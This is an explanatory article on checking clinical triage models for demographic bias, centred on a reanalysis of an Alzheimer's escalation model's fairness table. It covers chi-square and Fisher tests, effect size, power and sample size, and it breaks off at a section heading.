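# Checking clinical triage models for demographic bias: what comparing escalated and non-escalated patients can and cannot show

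## How a clinical triage model decides whom to escalate

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, or by who should receive a scarce resource such as an intensive-care bed or an expensive scan. A clinical triage model is a computer program that does part of this sorting. It calculates a number from information the hospital already holds about each patient and uses that number to select patients for further testing or for review by a nurse or doctor. Selecting a patient in this way is called escalation, and a group's escalation rate is the share of its patients whom the model escalates.

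Escalation determines which patients get a closer look, so a model that makes more errors for one group can harm that group. Hospitals and researchers therefore check triage models for bias, meaning a difference in treatment between groups that medical need does not justify. A common check compares escalated and non-escalated patients for differences in gender, race, education or genetic risk. How much this comparison can show depends on how the model selects patients and what happens to those it escalates.

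### Scores and thresholds

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, has the basic parts of a triage model but needs no machine learning. Nurses give points for abnormal vital signs and add them up. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) ties each total to a response: 0 to 4 stays with the ward staff, 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more calls for an urgent or emergency response. The total is the score, and 5 and 7 are thresholds, the values at which the response changes. When the total is 5, the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to escalate by immediately informing the medical team, requesting an urgent assessment and repeating the measurements at least hourly. A patient who scores 0 needs checking only every twelve hours.

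Machine-learning alerts keep this structure but replace the points with a fitted model. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of admissions at a Korean university hospital that used DeepCARS, a commercial system whose maker employs some of the authors. DeepCARS computes a risk score from 0 to 100 whenever staff record four routine vital signs, and the hospital had set the alert at 95. Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 (about 8%) reached 95 at least once. Cardiac arrest on the ward occurred in 1.58% of these admissions and 0.07% of the rest, or roughly 46 and 23 arrests. About a third of the arrests therefore happened to patients who had never triggered an alert, while more than 98% of the flagged admissions passed without an arrest, perhaps in some cases because staff acted on the alert.

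A lower escalation threshold catches more of the patients in trouble but also flags more who are fine, so whoever sets it is choosing which error to reduce. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* describes one sepsis model that correctly cleared 98% of patients without sepsis but caught only 26% of those with it, and another that cleared 64% of patients without sepsis and caught 90% of those with it. These are different models, but moving the threshold on either would reduce one error and increase the other.

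In emergency departments, a triage model usually outputs a level of urgency, and a person makes the final decision. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in three American emergency departments that estimates each arriving patient's chance of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. The system uses set thresholds to convert these probabilities into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the triage nurse can accept or overrule. After the hospitals introduced it, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Because the nurse's final level can differ from the model's recommendation, an auditor has to decide which of the two to examine.

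When a model selects patients for an expensive test, the number of tests available often determines the score threshold. For a Swedish breast-screening trial, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*) used an AI model to score the mammograms of 59,354 women. They offered a place in the trial to women whose mammogram had looked normal but whose score was in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 who had an MRI scan, 36 had a cancer that the mammogram had not revealed.

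### A two-stage model for Alzheimer's disease

Hou, Tang and Jin (2025), in *An Adaptive Machine Learning Triage Framework for Predicting Alzheimer's Disease Progression*, built a model that selects patients for costly tests. The patients have mild cognitive impairment, meaning their memory or thinking has measurably declined but they still manage daily life. Many develop Alzheimer's disease, others stay stable, and some return to normal. The aim is to predict who will develop Alzheimer's within two years. Brain scans and tests of spinal fluid proteins predict this much better than memory tests do, but they are too expensive and invasive to give to everybody.

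The framework has three models. The Basic Model estimates the probability of progression from nine inexpensive inputs: age, gender, race, education, three cognitive test scores, and the patient's variants of the APOE gene (nine in total if APOE4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and APOE2 are counted separately). The Advanced Model estimates the same probability from those nine inputs and 329 more from spinal fluid and positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that can show the disease's protein deposits in the brain. The Triage Model uses only the first nine inputs to produce an escalation score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.05, the patient has the advanced tests and the Advanced Model makes the prediction; otherwise the Basic Model's prediction stands.

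To train the Triage Model, Hou and colleagues needed past cases with an answer attached: was escalation worthwhile for this patient or not? They derived the answer from the other two models. They define the certainty of a prediction as its distance from 0.5,

*c* = |*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the predicted probability of progression. A prediction of 0.5 has certainty 0, and a prediction of 0 or 1 has the maximum, 0.5. Escalation counts as worthwhile if the Advanced Model's certainty exceeds the Basic Model's by more than 0.2.

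Suppose the Basic Model gives a patient a 0.55 probability of progressing and the Advanced Model gives 0.90. Certainty rises from 0.05 to 0.40, a gain of 0.35, so the case is labeled as worth escalating in the training data. If the Basic Model had given 0.10, certainty would already be 0.40 and could rise by at most 0.10, so the case would be labeled as not worth escalating whatever the scan found. The same is true for every patient the Basic Model puts below 0.2 or above 0.8. A patient who is not escalated may therefore look clearly stable or very likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, so non-escalation does not necessarily mean low risk.

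Under this definition, the training data can record an escalation as not worthwhile even when the tests reverse the prediction. If the Basic Model puts a patient at 0.75 and the Advanced Model puts the same patient at 0.25, the certainty is 0.25 both times, so the gain is zero. The definition also ignores whether the more confident prediction turned out to be right. It is a workable stand-in for need, meaning whether the patient would benefit from escalation, but the two can differ.

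The Triage Model's threshold of 0.05 applies to the likelihood that testing will improve the prediction, not directly to the risk of Alzheimer's. It is easy to misread because in many clinical tools a 5% threshold refers to the risk of the illness itself. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, for example, uses a 5% threshold for heart complications after surgery and equates it with flagging about 19 patients for each event found. Hou and colleagues chose 0.05 by plotting, on the training data, the share of patients left to the Basic Model against the error rate among them. The error rate dropped sharply, to 8.0%, at a share of 19%, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.05. Because this threshold is so low, the framework escalates about 80% of patients and in effect selects the minority who can skip the tests. The Korean alert, by comparison, flagged 8%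 of admissions.

One patient in the paper scored 0.50 and went on to advanced testing. The patient's result on ADAS-11, a cognitive test on which higher is worse, suggested decline, but a good result on the MMSE, a short memory and orientation test, and the absence of APOE4 suggested otherwise. A second patient did well on both tests, also lacked APOE4, and scored 0.04, just under the threshold for escalation. Hou and colleagues judged the first patient's results contradictory and the second's coherent, and they wanted the model to distinguish patients in this way.

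The data came from 1,142 participants with mild cognitive impairment in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running American study. Only 551 of them had the advanced measurements. Hou and colleagues randomly set aside 100 of these 551 as a test set and trained the Advanced and Triage Models on the other 451. The Basic Model could use all 1,042 participants outside the test set. The main metric is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who progressed above a randomly chosen patient who did not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The counts below follow from the reported recall and precision for the 100 test patients, 31 of whom progressed.

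| Who gets the advanced tests | AUROC | Progressing patients identified (of 31) | False alarms (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Basic Model alone) | 0.791 | 18 | 15 |
| Everybody (Advanced Model alone) | 0.915 | 28 | 15 |
| The 80% whom the Triage Model selects | 0.928 | 28 | 14 |
| The 80% with the least certain basic predictions | 0.926 | 28 | 14 |
| A random 80% | 0.890 | 25 | 14 |

The advanced tests clearly help. Leaving a fifth of patients without them did not measurably worsen the results, and at the researchers' prices it saves about $80,000 of the $400,000 cost of testing 100 patients. The advantage of 0.928 over 0.915 is too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.10) and reflects a difference of one false alarm. The Triage Model also barely differs from a much simpler rule, which escalates the patients whose basic prediction is closest to 0.5. Hou and colleagues respond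 that their model is trained directly on the expected gain, that its decisions are easier to explain, and that it could be extended to choose among several tests. These are reasonable points about the design, but they are not evidence that the model selects patients better.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a model can rank them well even if every probability it gives is too high. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC with a measure of clinical usefulness and a calibration plot, which shows, for example, whether 20% of the patients given a 20% risk actually have the outcome. Hou and colleagues report no calibration results, either for the whole test set or for any group within it.

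Blood tests have entered routine Alzheimer's care as an inexpensive way to decide who needs a more expensive test. *Clinical practice guideline for blood‐based biomarkers* (Palmqvist, Whitson and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a triage test have at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and that PET or spinal fluid testing confirm a positive result. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, by Belgian experts, recommends the same confirmatory tests for indeterminate blood results. The Belgian rule is more similar to the Triage Model, since both select patients for whom the less expensive information is inconclusive.

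### Escalation as benefit and as burden

Whether a high escalation rate benefits a group depends on what escalation leads to. In the Alzheimer's case, it can lead to treatment for some patients. *Eligibility for amyloid targeting therapies among primary care patients with cognitive symptoms* explains that the recommendations for prescribing lecanemab and donanemab, two antibody drugs for early Alzheimer's disease, require a positive spinal-fluid or PET result. A patient who should have been tested but wasn't may therefore miss the drug as well as the diagnosis.

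The same tests are a burden to a patient who learns nothing from them. To collect spinal fluid, a clinician numbs the lower back and inserts a thin needle, which takes about half an hour. *Clinical use of biomarkers in the era of Alzheimer's disease treatments* calls the procedure very safe, with fewer than 5% of patients needing a second procedure to stop a headache caused by leaking fluid. Milder side effects are common. In *Safety of Lumbar Punctures in Older Adults*, 37% of 548 research volunteers reported a headache afterwards and 25% reported back pain. Hou and colleagues count avoided testing as a benefit to patients. In the Swedish trial, doctors scanned 559 women and took biopsies from 71, of whom about half had cancer and half did not.

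*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) calls a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the person concerned. For example, a patient benefits from a high score when places in a programme are rationed, and a parent benefits from a low score on a screen for child abuse. Many medical predictions are non-polar, because patient and doctor both want the right answer. Alzheimer's triage looks non-polar as long as anyone who would benefit can have the tests. If scanner time or money runs short, patients begin to compete for the tests, and a high escalation score becomes an advantage.

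The mistakes an audit should look for depend on whether escalation benefits or burdens patients. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) argues that the main concern should be missing people in need when a programme provides a benefit, and wrongly singling people out when it imposes a penalty. Escalation to a lumbar puncture involves both concerns, because the procedure is invasive but may lead to drug treatment. If a model escalated 90% of women and 70% of men, the women might be getting better diagnoses or more unnecessary punctures, and an auditor could not tell which from the two percentages alone.

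### What an audit can ask

Auditors checking a triage model for bias may be asking any of three questions, each of which needs different data. The easiest to answer is whether escalation rates differ between groups, which requires only a list of decisions and each patient's group. Statistical parity means that these rates are equal in all groups, regardless of need. Paulus and Kent describe a departure from it as "probably the most common (and least rigorous) notion of unfairness".

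Checking whether errors differ between groups is harder, because the auditor must also know which patients needed escalation. The auditor can then compare how often the model misses patients in need and how often it escalates patients needlessly. Error-rate parity means that both rates are equal across groups. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, distinguish this from calibration within groups, which means that a given risk score corresponds to the same observed risk in every group. The study of the Alzheimer's framework does not directly show who needed escalation. It records who progressed within two years, which is not the same as who would have benefited from a scan.

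The remaining question is whether group membership itself changes the decision. Would this patient have received the same answer if they had been a man, or white, with all else equal? Chakradeo and colleagues encourage clinicians to ask such "what if" questions, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) formalizes them as counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction would be the same if the person's protected attribute had been different. The question matters for the Triage Model because gender, race and education are among its nine inputs and can change the score directly. It is easy to rerun the software with one field changed, but much harder to work out what else about a patient would have been different. Paulus and Kent warn that answering such causal questions from observational data requires assumptions that nobody can verify.

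Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model can escalate 80% of patients in each of two groups and still miss far more of the patients in need in one group than in the other. A model that ignores race can still escalate groups at different rates because they differ in how ill they are. The fairness table in the appendix to Hou and colleagues' paper compares the demographic make-up of escalated and non-escalated patients, so it addresses only the question about rates.

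## The test on escalated and non-escalated patients

The fairness table in Hou and colleagues' appendix has columns for escalated patients (in percentages), non-escalated patients (also in percentages), and p-values. Hou and colleagues do not name the test behind the p-values. For categorical characteristics, such as gender or race, researchers normally use a contingency test, which checks whether two categorical variables are associated. In a triage audit, the variables are the patient's group and the model's decision. The chi-square test is the most common contingency test, and Fisher's exact test is the usual substitute when counts are small.

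### From counts to a p-value

A contingency table counts the patients in each combination of group and decision. Suppose a model scores 50 men and 50 women and escalates 80 of the 100:

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 | 14 | 50 | 72% |
| Women | 44 | 6 | 50 | 88% |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the auditor holds up against these counts. Here it is independence: knowing a patient's gender tells you nothing about whether the model escalated them. Penn State's online statistics course gives the count that independence predicts for each cell:

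expected count = row total × column total ÷ grand total.

For escalated men this is 50 × 80 ÷ 100 = 40, and for escalated women it is also 40. The two non-escalated cells each have an expected count of 10. Every observed count is therefore 4 patients away from its expected count. The chi-square statistic squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected.

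In the example, χ² = 16/40 + 16/40 + 16/10 + 16/10 = 4.0. The 20 patients whom the model did not escalate contribute 3.2 of that total, because a gap of 4 patients is larger relative to an expected 10 than to an expected 40. When a model escalates most patients, as the Alzheimer's model does, the result depends heavily on the few it does not escalate.

The threshold for an unusually large χ² depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the row and column totals are fixed. This number is (rows − 1) × (columns − 1). A table with two groups and two decisions has one degree of freedom, because the totals and the count of 36 escalated men determine the other three counts. A table with three APOE4 categories and two decisions has two. If the null hypothesis is true, χ² has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 with one degree of freedom and a 5% chance of exceeding 5.99 with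 two.

The p-value puts the test statistic on a common scale. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the chance of getting a test statistic at least this large when every assumption behind the calculation holds, including the null hypothesis. For χ² = 4.0 with one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.046, just under the conventional 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Because the calculation assumes that the model treats men and women alike, this result can't be read as a 4.6% chance that it does.

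The p-value from a chi-square test depends on more assumptions than the null hypothesis. The test also assumes that each patient appears in the table once and that patients are independent of one another. Hospital data often violate these assumptions because the same person may come in five times in a year. A small p-value may then result more from a few frequent visitors than from the model.

### Make-up and escalation rates

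Hou and colleagues compared the make-up of the escalated and non-escalated groups. An auditor interested in statistical parity would more naturally compare the escalation rates of men and women. Both comparisons test whether gender and escalation are independent. If they are, men and women have the same escalation rate, and the escalated and non-escalated groups contain the same share of men. Swapping the table's rows and columns doesn't change the expected counts, so χ² and the p-value stay the same. Statisticians distinguish a test of homogeneity, which compares separate samples, from a test of independence, which sorts a single sample by two characteristics, but Penn State shows that the arithmetic is identical.

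The percentages are quite different, though. In the example, men make up 45% of the escalated patients (36 of 80) and 70% of the non-escalated patients (14 of 20), a gap of 25 points, while the escalation rates of 72% and 88% are 16 points apart. To work out the escalation rates from the 45% and the 70%, a reader also needs to know what share of all patients the model escalated.

When a minority group is small, comparing the demographic makeup of escalated and non-escalated patients can make a large difference in escalation rates look minor. Hou and colleagues' test set had 96 White patients and 4 others. Suppose the model had escalated 78 of the White patients and 2 of the others. The escalation rates would be 81% for White patients and 50% for the others, but White patients would make up 97.5% of the escalated group and 90% of the non-escalated group, a much smaller difference.

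Sometimes an auditor can't calculate escalation rates from the sample. Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, explains that which percentages in a table are meaningful depends on how the researchers collected the data. If an auditor pulls the records of 100 escalated and 100 non-escalated patients, half of the sample is escalated whatever the model does in practice. The demographic make-up of the escalated and non-escalated patients is still meaningful, and so is the test, but an escalation rate calculated for each demographic group is not. An audit that includes every patient the model scored avoids this problem.

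### Small groups and Fisher's exact test

The chi-square p-value is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are low. According to *Statistics decrypted*, researchers should switch to Fisher's exact test if any expected count in a 2 × 2 table is below 5, or if more than 20% of the expected counts in a larger table are. Even a table with a large total can have expected counts this low. With 80% of 100 patients escalated, the 4 who were not White have expected counts of 3.2 escalated and 0.8 not escalated.

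Fisher's test dispenses with the approximation. As *Operating with Data* describes it, the method is to find every table that has the same row and column totals as the real one and calculate probabilities from that complete set. For 4 patients among 100, of whom the model escalates 80, there are only five possible tables:

| Escalated, out of the 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under independence | 0.403 | 0.419 | 0.153 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

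The two-sided p-value adds the probability of the observed table to the probabilities of all other tables that are no more probable than it. If the model had escalated 2 of the 4, as in the example above, *p* would be 0.153 + 0.023 + 0.001, or about 0.18. Rates of 81% and 50% would be reported as "no significant difference". *p* would fall below 0.05 only if the model escalated one or none of the four.

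Guides differ on when to use Fisher's test. *Operating with Data* suggests considering it for any study with fewer than 100 subjects and argues that using it on unpaired data is never wrong. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI models, associates it with data sets of typically under 20 observations and warns that it is conservative, meaning it can miss real differences. The Fisher–Freeman–Halton test extends it to tables with more than two rows or columns. The pharmacy survey *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics* shows how to report these choices. Its methods section gives the rule for expected counts, the test used when a table fails the rule, and the number of simulated tables (200,000) used to calculate the p-values for larger tables.

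### Effect size

A p-value mixes the size of a difference with the number of patients. Doubling every count in the example of 50 men and 50 women leaves the escalation rates at 72% and 88%, but χ² doubles to 8.0 and the p-value falls from 0.046 to 0.005. To describe the strength of the association on its own, researchers often use Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ² ÷ (*n* × *k*)),

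where *n* is the number of patients and *k* is the smaller of (rows − 1) and (columns − 1). V runs from 0, no association, to 1, a perfect one. In the example it is 0.2 with 100 patients and 0.2 with 200. For a sense of the scale, Albert reports on 671 surgical patients of whom 42% of those with nausea also vomited, against 2% of those without. That very obvious association has a V of 0.52.

Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026), in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, calculated p-values and V for 413,893 emergency cases at a Boston hospital, where staff made the decisions without a model. At each of five levels of urgency, they tested whether the way a case ended (discharge home or to another facility, for example) was associated with the patient's race, gender, age, insurance or language. They expected nearly every association to be statistically significant with so many cases,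 so they relied mainly on effect size.

Their results for race show why. V was 0.049 among the most urgent cases, with *p* below 0.001, and 0.046 among the least urgent, with *p* at 0.808. The association is nearly as strong in the least urgent cases, but the p-values differ because there were far fewer of those cases. Anyone who read only the p-values would report a racial difference among the most urgent cases and none among the least urgent.

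The value of V is more useful than a verbal label, because papers label the same value differently. *Researcher profiles, proposal submission, and project approval* uses the common convention for tables with two rows or two columns, in which V is very small below 0.10, small from 0.10, moderate from 0.30 and large from 0.50. Andreswari and colleagues treat those figures as upper limits, so they call 0.049 "small" and 0.37 "large", where the convention would call them very small and moderate. *Use of Probiotics with Antibiotics* adjusts for larger tables by dividing each threshold by √*k*, where *k* is 2 for a table with three insurance categories and five outcomes. The threshold for "large" in such a table is therefore 0.35, and a V of 0.37 would exceed it.

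A high V doesn't show what produced the association either. The highest values in the Boston study, up to about 0.5, were for insurance and language. But discharge destination was missing for 289,265 of the cases, about 70%, and language was unknown for 222,078. Andreswari and colleagues kept "unknown" as a category. If the same cases tend to lack both, much of the association may come from gaps in the records. They also had no data on patients' other illnesses, and they advise caution.

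V can also understate a difference that affects a small group. In the imagined case where the model escalates 81% of White patients and 50% of the other four, V is only 0.15, which the convention labels small. The formula weights a gap by how many people are in each group, so a 31-point gap that affects 4% of patients adds little to V. An auditor checking how the model treats that 4% needs the escalation rates as well.

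### Reading the Alzheimer's fairness table

Hou and colleagues compare escalated and non-escalated patients and report *p* = 0.77 for gender, 0.97 for race, 0.93 for education and 0.81 for APOE2. Only APOE4, a genetic risk factor, differs significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.02). They take this as a sign that the model's decisions follow "known clinical factors, not demographic bias".

The table gives percentages and no counts, so a reader who wants to check the p-values has to reconstruct the numbers. The framework escalates about 80% of patients and the test set has 100, which suggests 80 escalated patients and 20 others. For APOE4, the percentages then convert into whole people. The expected counts under independence are in brackets:

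| Copies of APOE4 | Escalated | Not escalated | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 (28.0) | 11 (7.0) | 69% |
| 1 | 36 (33.6) | 6 (8.4) | 86% |
| 2 | 20 (18.4) | 3 (4.6) | 87% |

These counts give χ² = 4.4 with two degrees of freedom, and *p* = 0.11. On this reconstruction, the APOE4 result is not significant at the 0.05 level, so it no longer differs from the demographic characteristics in significance. But its V is 0.21, still much higher than for gender (0.02) or race (0.04). Combining patients with one and two copies into a single group of carriers gives *p* = 0.04, which is closer to the published figure but doesn't match it.

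The same calculation for the other rows gives 0.81 for gender, 0.99 for race, 0.89 for education and 0.79 for APOE2. These are close to the published values, and none of the differences would change a conclusion. The race row fails the rule on expected counts because five of its eight cells have expected counts below 5. An ordinary chi-square test would therefore have been the wrong choice for that row.

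The table may describe some other set of patients. With the same APOE4 percentages and an 80/20 split, a p-value of 0.02 requires roughly 180 patients. The training set doesn't fit either, because its 451 patients would give a p-value well below 0.001. Other rows show that the non-escalated group can't have had only 20 patients. The table lists 2% of non-escalated patients as Asian, but one patient in a group of 20 is 5%. For one patient to round to 2%, the group needs at least about 40 people.

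Comparing the table with the paper's own description of its patients raises a larger difficulty. If 85% of escalated patients and 88% of non-escalated patients are White, then the share of White patients overall has to lie between 85% and 88%, however many the model escalated. In the table below, the middle column combines the two groups at 80/20:

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Implied overall | Test set | Training set |
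|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 55% | 58% | 56% | 58% | 55% |
| White | 85% | 88% | 86% | 96% | 94% |
| Black | 10% | 8% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| No APOE4 copy | 30% | 55% | 35% | 55% | 53% |
| Two APOE4 copies | 25% | 15% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| No APOE2 copy | 10% | 12% | 10% | 95% | 92% |

The fairness table's gender split is consistent with the test set, but its racial split is not. The table implies about ten Black patients per hundred, while the test set had one per hundred. The table's share of patients without APOE4 is about 20 points too low. Its education split looks doubtful because it puts roughly a quarter of patients below 12 years of schooling, while the test set averaged 16.6 years with a standard deviation of 2.4. Someone probably swapped the labels in the APOE2 row, since it shows about 90% of patients carrying APOE2, which is uncommon.

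The published information doesn't show how this happened. The table may describe a different sample or an earlier version of the data, or it may contain copying errors. The paper's other demographic table has a few small errors of this kind. Its heading lists 541 patients in the training set, but the rows add up to 451, and it gives 3 patients out of 100 as 1.0%. The counts behind the fairness table would probably resolve the question quickly.

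None of this shows that the model is biased, and the discrepancies don't affect the paper's main results on accuracy and cost. The fairness analysis is one paragraph and one table in the appendix to a short paper, and Hou and colleagues say they will examine fairness systematically in a larger cohort. But until someone clarifies which patients the table describes, its p-values, including the one for APOE4, are poor evidence for or against bias in the model.

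### What an audit table should report

Most of this reconstruction would have been unnecessary if the table had included counts. An audit table should show which patients it covers, for instance "all 100 patients in the test set", and give the number escalated and the total for each group. A reader can use those two numbers to calculate the escalation rates, the make-up of each group, χ² and V, and to notice when a row doesn't match the rest of the paper. The table should also have a separate row for patients with missing information.

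The auditor should name the test and say whether any categories were combined, because combining them can move a p-value across 0.05, as with APOE4. The number of tests also matters, because if nothing differs between the groups, five independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting standards for health research, lists Lang and Altman's SAMPL guideline (2015) for basic statistics of this kind.

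Each rate, or each difference between rates, also needs a confidence interval. Greenland and colleagues describe a 95% interval as the range of values that a test would not reject at the 0.05 level, given the study's other assumptions. They argue that estimating the size of an effect and its uncertainty matters far more than sorting results into significant and non-significant. With the reconstructed counts, the APOE4 row would look like this:

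| Copies of APOE4 | Escalated / total | Escalation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 / 35 | 69% | 52% to 81% |
| 1 | 36 / 42 | 86% | 72% to 93% |
| 2 | 20 / 23 | 87% | 68% to 95% |

Reporting escalation rates with an interval helps even more for gender. The percentages in the gender row best match whole-number counts of 44 of 56 men escalated (79%) and 36 of 44 women (82%). The rate is 3 points higher for women, with a 95% interval from 12 points higher for men to 19 points higher for women. The published table summarizes this difference only as *p* = 0.77.

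## Why a non-significant result says little

In their Alzheimer's fairness table, Hou and colleagues found no significant difference in gender, race or education between escalated and non-escalated patients. This doesn't show that there is no difference. A test can easily miss a difference that exists, and in an audit of 100 patients it usually will unless the difference is very large. Even equal escalation rates might not make the model fair, because groups can differ in need.

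Statisticians have warned about this mistake for decades, and the warning now appears in work on medical AI. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) compare it to concluding that a model is fair without sufficient evidence. They add that small samples, rare events and small disadvantaged groups make the problem worse.

### What a p-value above 0.05 means

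A p-value above 0.05 for gender means only that the data would not be unusual if the model escalated men and women at the same rate. The same data may be just as consistent with a ten-point gap. Greenland and colleagues note that the data would fit many other hypotheses too. The usual test checks only the hypothesis of no difference, so its p-value can't show which other hypotheses the data also fit.

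*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a one-page note in the *BMJ*, is the best-known statement of the problem. It describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections into the veins for patients with internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the smallest difference they considered worthwhile existed, the trial had a 5% chance of finding it, the same as the false-positive rate of a test at the 0.05 level. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

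The same mistake can delay an effective treatment. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five showed a statistically significant effect, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The non-significant results had long obscured this benefit.

Training in statistics doesn't reliably prevent the error. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret such results, and found misunderstandings in every group. In research with Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

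Even a p-value as high as 0.97, which the Alzheimer's table gives for race, is far from proof that two groups have equal rates. It means that the observed gap was close to zero for a sample of that size, but the true gap may still be large. If the groups really do have equal rates and the sample is reasonably large, every p-value is about equally likely, so values between 0.95 and 1 occur about as often as values between 0.45 and 0.50. This follows from the formulas in *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001).

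With very small groups, even a p-value of 1 is uninformative. In the earlier sample of 100 patients, 4 were not White, and the model escalates 80 patients in total. If it escalates 3 of those 4, that is the most likely result when escalation is independent of race, so Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 1.00. Yet the 95% confidence interval for that group's escalation rate runs from about 30% to 95%.

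### How many patients an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of patients and the significance level. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

To compare two escalation rates, the approximate number of patients needed in each group is

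*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two escalation rates the auditor wants to tell apart. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. If a model escalates 80% of one group and 70% of another, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 patients per group. For rates of 80% and 75%, it gives about 1,090. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

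Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. It divides each group's variance term, *p*(1 − *p*), by that group's share of the sample, so a small group raises the total sharply:

| Escalation rates | Make-up of the sample | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | Half from each group | 580 |
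| 80% and 75% | Half from each group | 2,180 |
| 80% and 70% | 5% from the group at 70% | 3,400 |
| 80% and 70% | 5% from the group at 80% | 2,700 |

In the third row, only about 170 of the 3,400 patients belong to the small group. Most of the uncertainty comes from those 170, so the other 3,230 add little. An auditor who can choose whose records to pull should take far more from the small group than its share of the population. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split makes each group's sample size proportional to the standard deviation of the measure in that group. For rates of 80% and 70%, this split is nearly even and reduces the total sample from 3,400 to about 580. Sampling by group leaves each group's escalation rate meaningful, unlike sampling by the model's decision.

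Comparing errors takes more patients than comparing escalation rates. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. Detecting a 9-point gap between Black and White people in the share predicted to have a high income required 855 people. Detecting an 11-point gap in the share of actual high earners whom the model identified required 1,379, even though the gap was larger, because only people who had high incomes count towards that comparison. In a triage audit, only patients who needed escalation count towards a comparison of missed cases, and there may be few of them. In the Alzheimer's test set, for example, 31 of the 100 patients progressed.

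### The gender gap in the Alzheimer's test set

The test set has 58 men and 42 women. If the model escalates 80% of patients overall, the approximate chance that an audit of this size finds a significant gender difference is as follows:

| True gap in escalation rates | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% |
| 10 points | 23% |
| 15 points | 46% |
| 20 points | 69% |
| 23 points | 81% |

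The audit can reliably detect only gaps of about 23 percentage points or more. If the model escalated 90% of men and 67% of women, one such audit in five would still find no significant difference. With a ten-point gap, more than three in four audits would find no significant difference.

These figures also show that the published *p* = 0.77 for gender is only weak evidence of equal rates. If men and women had equal rates, 23% of audits would produce a p-value that high or higher. With a ten-point gap, about 11% would, so such a result is about twice as likely under equality. A p-value of exactly 0.5 would be about 1.5 times as likely under equality, and one of 0.97 about twice as likely, so even a p-value near 1 would hardly strengthen the case for equality.

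The test set contains only one Black patient, so it allows no useful conclusion about Black patients. Fisher's test gives *p* = 1.00 if the model escalates that patient and *p* = 0.20 if it doesn't, so neither decision could produce a significant result. An ordinary chi-square test would give *p* = 0.04 if the patient isn't escalated, but only because the test relies on an approximation that doesn't hold for a group of one. Ten Black patients, the number implied by the fairness table, would be more informative but still far too few to reveal a ten-point gap.

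The confidence interval for the gender difference in escalation rates is wide. The whole-number reconstruction gave an interval from 12 points higher for men to 19 points higher for women. Applying the table's percentages directly to the test set's 58 men and 42 women, again assuming that the model escalated 80 of the 100, gives a rate 2 points higher for women. The interval then runs from 14 points higher for men to 18 points higher for women. Either way, the data are compatible with equal rates and with a ten-point gap in either direction.

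### Power calculated after the audit

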